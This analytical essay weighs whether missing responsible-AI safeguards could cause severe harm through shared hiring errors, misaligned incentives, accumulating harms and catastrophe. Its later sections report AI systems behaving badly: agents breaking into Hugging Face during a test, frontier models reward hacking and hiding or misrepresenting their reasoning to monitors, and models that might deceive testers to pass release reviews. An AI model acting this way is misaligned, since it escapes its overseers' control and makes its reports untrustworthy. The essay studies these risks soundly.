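SB 53's definition is easier to apply than most because an investigator can count deaths and add up damage. But it excludes many harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different towns, no single incident would come near the threshold. Robodebt would not count either, because the wrongful debts built up over several years and no frontier model was involved. The definition also excludes discrimination and damage to elections, however widespread. SB 53 is therefore a reasonable test for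 sudden disasters, but harm that spreads or builds up slowly needs the broader definition.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a lack of responsible AI could cause severe harm rests on five premises:

1. Organisations use AI, or soon will, in ways that can affect very large numbers of people.
2. Without adequate safeguards, some of these systems will fail or people will misuse them.
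3. Some of those failures could grow into severe harm.
4. Responsible AI practices would prevent or limit a meaningful share of that harm.
5. Other protections, such as existing law, competition and society's ability to recover, would not prevent enough of it.

The claim that missing safeguards could cause severe harm to society is fairly easy to defend, because it requires only one plausible route to such harm. To justify an expensive safeguard, a company or government also needs some idea of how likely the harm is.

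Past cases support the first two premises well. Evidence for the fourth is encouraging for a few practices but thin for most. The third premise moves from harm to individuals to harm to society, which could happen in at least four ways: many organisations could make the same error, companies could neglect risks that fall on other people, small harms could accumulate, or one system could cause a catastrophe.

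### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose ten employers each have a 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same hiring tool and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is one in ten.

If 10,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers, about 10,000 of their 100,000 applications will be wrongly rejected, whether the employers make independent errors or share one tool. With independent errors, about 6,500 people get at least one wrongful rejection, and almost certainly nobody gets ten. With the shared tool, about 1,000 people get ten wrongful rejections and the other 9,000 get none. Employers who each checked their own error rate would notice no difference.

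*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. With two employers and the error rates above, a shared tool scores 10, because 10% of qualified people are rejected by both employers instead of 1%.

Real hiring data show a milder version of the pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended them or not. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so ten independent decisions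 at that rate would exclude only about 0.02% of people. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the paper's more careful calculation also found more exclusion than chance would produce.

They then analysed an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent of one another. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the kinds of job, so the shared supplier may not explain the whole difference in results. Applicants to pymetrics positions also had to wait 330 days before replaying the games, so one poor performance could affect their applications for almost a year.

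The pymetrics records do not show who was qualified, and some of the 4% may have suited none of the ten jobs. But some of the supplier's models would still have recommended them. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of these models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. People would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

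Pooling results across positions also hid racial gaps. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily passes the four-fifths comparison. But about 11% of individual positions failed it for black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of the applications from black applicants.

Sharing a tool can also make hiring worse for employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order, using either their own recruiter or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets the candidate ranked second. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm gets a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, which may correct a mistake. They proved that, under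 fairly mild conditions, some shared ranking always exists that each firm would rationally choose over its own recruiter, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used recruiters. This holds only when the shared ranking is modestly better than the recruiters, because everyone gains from using a ranking that is accurate enough.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the employers choose. Under a shared ranking, once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is first in line for the next job. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in 90. They accept that independent judgements bring in more information, although combining several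 algorithms into one might preserve that advantage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes, for the hiring market it models, that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

This is a good objection about jobs, but many decisions do not involve a fixed number of places. If several banks use the same faulty credit model, they may lend less, and nobody else gets the loan that a reliable borrower was refused. A welfare agency that wrongly accuses one parent of fraud does not clear another. Even in hiring, ten wrongful rejections probably do more damage to one person than one rejection does to each of ten people, because long unemployment can harm health and use up savings.

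Systems that share a general-purpose model do not always share its errors. In the 2022 experiments, systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often, but image classifiers built on a shared model did so less than classifiers trained from scratch. In the simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), exclusion was highest when every firm used the same language model. When firms used different models from one company, exclusion was only slightly higher than when they picked models at random.

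Shared errors in hiring can therefore hurt many people without endangering society. A larger danger would be a flaw that disabled hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day because they all relied on one model. None of these studies measures that risk, so the evidence for this route is strongest for the least severe harms. Some precautions are fairly cheap, such as keeping a second supplier or having people read a random sample of rejected applications.

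### When other people bear the cost

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on closer monitoring of its agents, and that this would reduce the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving to society is $200 million, four times the cost of the monitoring. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $20 million. It would lose $30 million by buying the monitoring, so it declines, even if nobody at the company is malicious or mistaken.

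More generally, a safeguard is worth its cost to society when

reduction in probability × total harm > cost of the safeguard

and worth it to the company when

company's share of the harm × reduction in probability × total harm > cost of the safeguard

In this example the company would have to bear a quarter of the harm before it bought the monitoring willingly.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose the company bears half of the harm, so the monitoring costs it $50 million and saves it $100 million. But the monitoring also delays its next model, and the company loses $100 million of business to its rival unless the rival accepts the same delay. The rival is in the same position. The table shows what the first company gains or loses in each case, compared with neither company buying the monitoring.

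| | Rival buys it | Rival does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company buys it | Gains $50 million | Loses $50 million |
| Company does not | Gains $100 million | No change |

Whatever its rival does, each company is $50 million better off without the monitoring. So neither buys it, although each would gain $50 million if both did. A rule that binds them both would solve the problem, so a company can sincerely ask for a law requiring something it does not do voluntarily.

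Liability narrows the gap by making the company bear more of the harm, but only up to what the company can pay. A start-up worth $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth at most $10 million to it, even if courts hold it liable for all the harm. Because causation is hard to prove, the share it can expect to pay is lower still.

Insurance can encourage companies to adopt safeguards if the premium depends on them. An insurer that covered the full $20 billion and knew the risks could charge the company about $200 million less once the company had the monitoring, which would be more than enough to pay for the monitoring. In practice, an insurer would probably limit its cover, and it has little history from which to calculate the risk of an AI disaster. If it charged careful and careless companies the same, insurance could weaken the reason to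 be careful.

Damage to its reputation gives the developer another reason to pay for monitoring. If the disaster would also cost the developer $4 billion in lost business, the monitoring saves it another $40 million on average. Added to the original $20 million, that is just enough to justify the cost. This incentive is strongest when customers find out what happened and can go elsewhere. It is weaker when the people harmed are not the ones paying, as with Hugging Face or the women in the Grok images.

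Companies sometimes give up revenue for safety, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a safeguard that prevents costly mistakes may pay for itself. But these incentives apply mainly to harms that would also hurt the company. In the McKinsey survey, more businesses worked on inaccuracy in 2025 than the year before and fewer worked on fairness, which is roughly what we would expect if companies choose safeguards based on their own losses.

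A more serious weakness is that nobody can measure the one-percentage-point reduction in risk. If the monitoring reduced the risk by only 0.2 points, the expected benefit to society would be $40 million, less than the $50 million cost, and the company would be right to refuse. Experts can easily disagree by more than that about rare disasters. The calculation explains why companies will tend to spend too little on protecting outsiders, but it doesn't show how much they should spend.

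### When small harms accumulate

Most arguments about an AI catastrophe involve a single terrible event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paper contrasts this with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

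Small harms from AI accumulate, much as individually trivial emissions add up to climate change. A local failure spreads through interdependent systems, and the effects reinforce each other. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed then does far more damage.

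Kasirzadeh writes about existential risk, which is a much higher threshold than severe harm. A country whose citizens stopped trusting election results would suffer severe harm even if it recovered within 20 years.

The illustration is a thought experiment, but two large studies in 2026 tested part of its mechanism, whether AI can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance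 would explain.

The AI seemed to outperform debaters because it produced more text. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters they had given extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. In the last experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

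But changing someone's mind is easier in a paid experiment than in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

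The secret version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could be zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle for the secret version was that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people with the secret version never saw it mentioned.

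Both studies found that AI is very persuasive when people argue with it. They also suggest that the effect on a whole population depends on how often people have such conversations and how long the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared.

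A one-point shift can still decide a close election, and a company could steer its chatbot for much longer than eight weeks. Open attempts are easier to notice. In May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, users could see that something was wrong. This evidence supports outside checks on chatbots' hidden instructions to catch secret steering, but it only weakly supports the fear that AI persuasion alone will bring down a democracy.

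Besides persuasion, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. People who think less critically might be easier to persuade, and the accumulative view concerns interactions like this. No experiment has yet shown such effects combining across a society.

Sceptics can object that almost any problem could be described as one more step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can say how close a society is to one. Societies also repair themselves, as when Dutch courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually stopped the benefits scandal.

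But those repairs took years and relied on courts and newspapers that people still trusted. If AI damaged those institutions first, later mistakes would take longer to correct. This is a good reason to prioritize safeguards that help people find and correct mistakes, such as appeals, labels on synthetic images and access for researchers, though it doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

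In the fourth route, a model contributes directly to a disaster. A person might use it to make a weapon or attack a power grid, or the model might act against its developer's wishes in a way that people cannot stop.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. Governments at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition. 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues kept full control of the content.

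According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real risk from biological and chemical weapons, because someone who knows how to make one still faces practical barriers. No combination of current methods prevents all failures, and agents are more dangerous because people have less time to step in. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* explains that safeguards are improving but have significant limits, and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace when a developer has published the model's weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the report treats loss of control as a hypothesized risk.

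The report appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack was a small, real example of a developer failing to contain its own model. It was far less severe than the scenario in the report, because people stopped the agents within days and repaired the damage.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

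The sources described two technical problems. The first is reward hacking. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, which undermines the usual way of catching reward hacking. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

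Neither company denied the account in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic may hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more time for security work.

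These anonymous accounts may not be representative, since Mills does not say what share of employees hold these views, and worried staff are probably more willing to speak to a reporter. Still, these people have seen models that outsiders cannot test, and some of their bosses have said similar things in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The accounts are good evidence that containment is failing in tests, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on what a model would do after escaping and how quickly people could respond.

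Critics of this fourth route note that no AI-assisted attack or runaway model has caused a disaster above California's threshold, and that warnings about technology have often been wrong. The usual reply is that if a harm is irreversible, proof would come too late to prevent it. That argument is not enough on its own, because it could justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster.

Several safeguards are worth having even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. One example is a firm rule for stopping tests, which would probably have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. The case for much more expensive measures, such as halting the training of new models, depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

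### The view that AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the argument's third and fifth premises. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. In their view, how organisations use a model matters more than what it can do in a laboratory, and organisations take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Organisations are slowest to do so where mistakes are dangerous, partly because existing law and regulators make them careful. This slow pace gives society time to notice problems and adapt.

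Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, better email filters may help more than a model that refuses to write them, because the model cannot distinguish a fraudulent request from an honest one. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. They do not dismiss the risks. Bengio and colleagues list an S. Kapoor and an A. Narayanan among the contributors to their report.

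Some of the evidence from 2026 fits their view well. AI's ability to persuade clearly had less effect over eight weeks of ordinary use than in a persuasive conversation in an experiment. Hugging Face also stopped the attack itself, and an openly available model helped it respond.

Slow adoption and existing law have not always prevented harm. Adoption has not been slow everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of American employers already use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. Existing law ended Robodebt, but only after about five years.

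A normal technology can also do severe harm. Cars have killed millions of people, and they became safer through seat belts, crash tests, licences and decades of argument about who should pay. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would count as responsible AI, especially the steps deployers would take. If they are right, the retailer's checks on its hiring tool matter more than most people think, and the most drastic limits on frontier models may be unnecessary.

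### The view that companies cannot contain frontier models

The opposite challenge, to the fourth premise, is that individual companies cannot make frontier models safe by acting responsibly, however sincerely they do so.

One reason adequate safeguards could be missing, even when a company has promised them, is that nobody knows how to build them. If developers keep making models smarter than people, one researcher told Mills, the models will "be able to trick us successfully". A release review would then approve a dangerous model because the model had passed its tests by deceiving the testers.

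The other reason is that one company's precautions do not oblige other companies to take any. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 6%, and most of that comes from the tenth. The nine companies' precautions greatly reduce the overall risk, but they cannot bring it below the tenth company's 5%. The nine may also relax their precautions if they are losing customers to the tenth.

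Critics who reason this way want industry-wide limits, and some want all developers to stop training more capable models. Part of the industry seems to agree with their reasoning. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while.

The weak point of this view is that industry-wide limits are hard to achieve. Governments would have to agree on them, check that developers in rival countries obeyed them, and deal with models whose weights anyone can already download. If only a few careful developers stopped, less careful ones might take the lead. Some employees suggest keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from a model that escapes during a test.

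Critics are right that a company's own rules are not enough for models it cannot reliably control, but it would be wrong to conclude that those rules are useless. Any limit on training would rely on developers to keep accurate records, report honest test results and let inspectors in. To stop a dangerous training run, a government would first have to learn about it, quite possibly from an employee who felt safe enough to report it.
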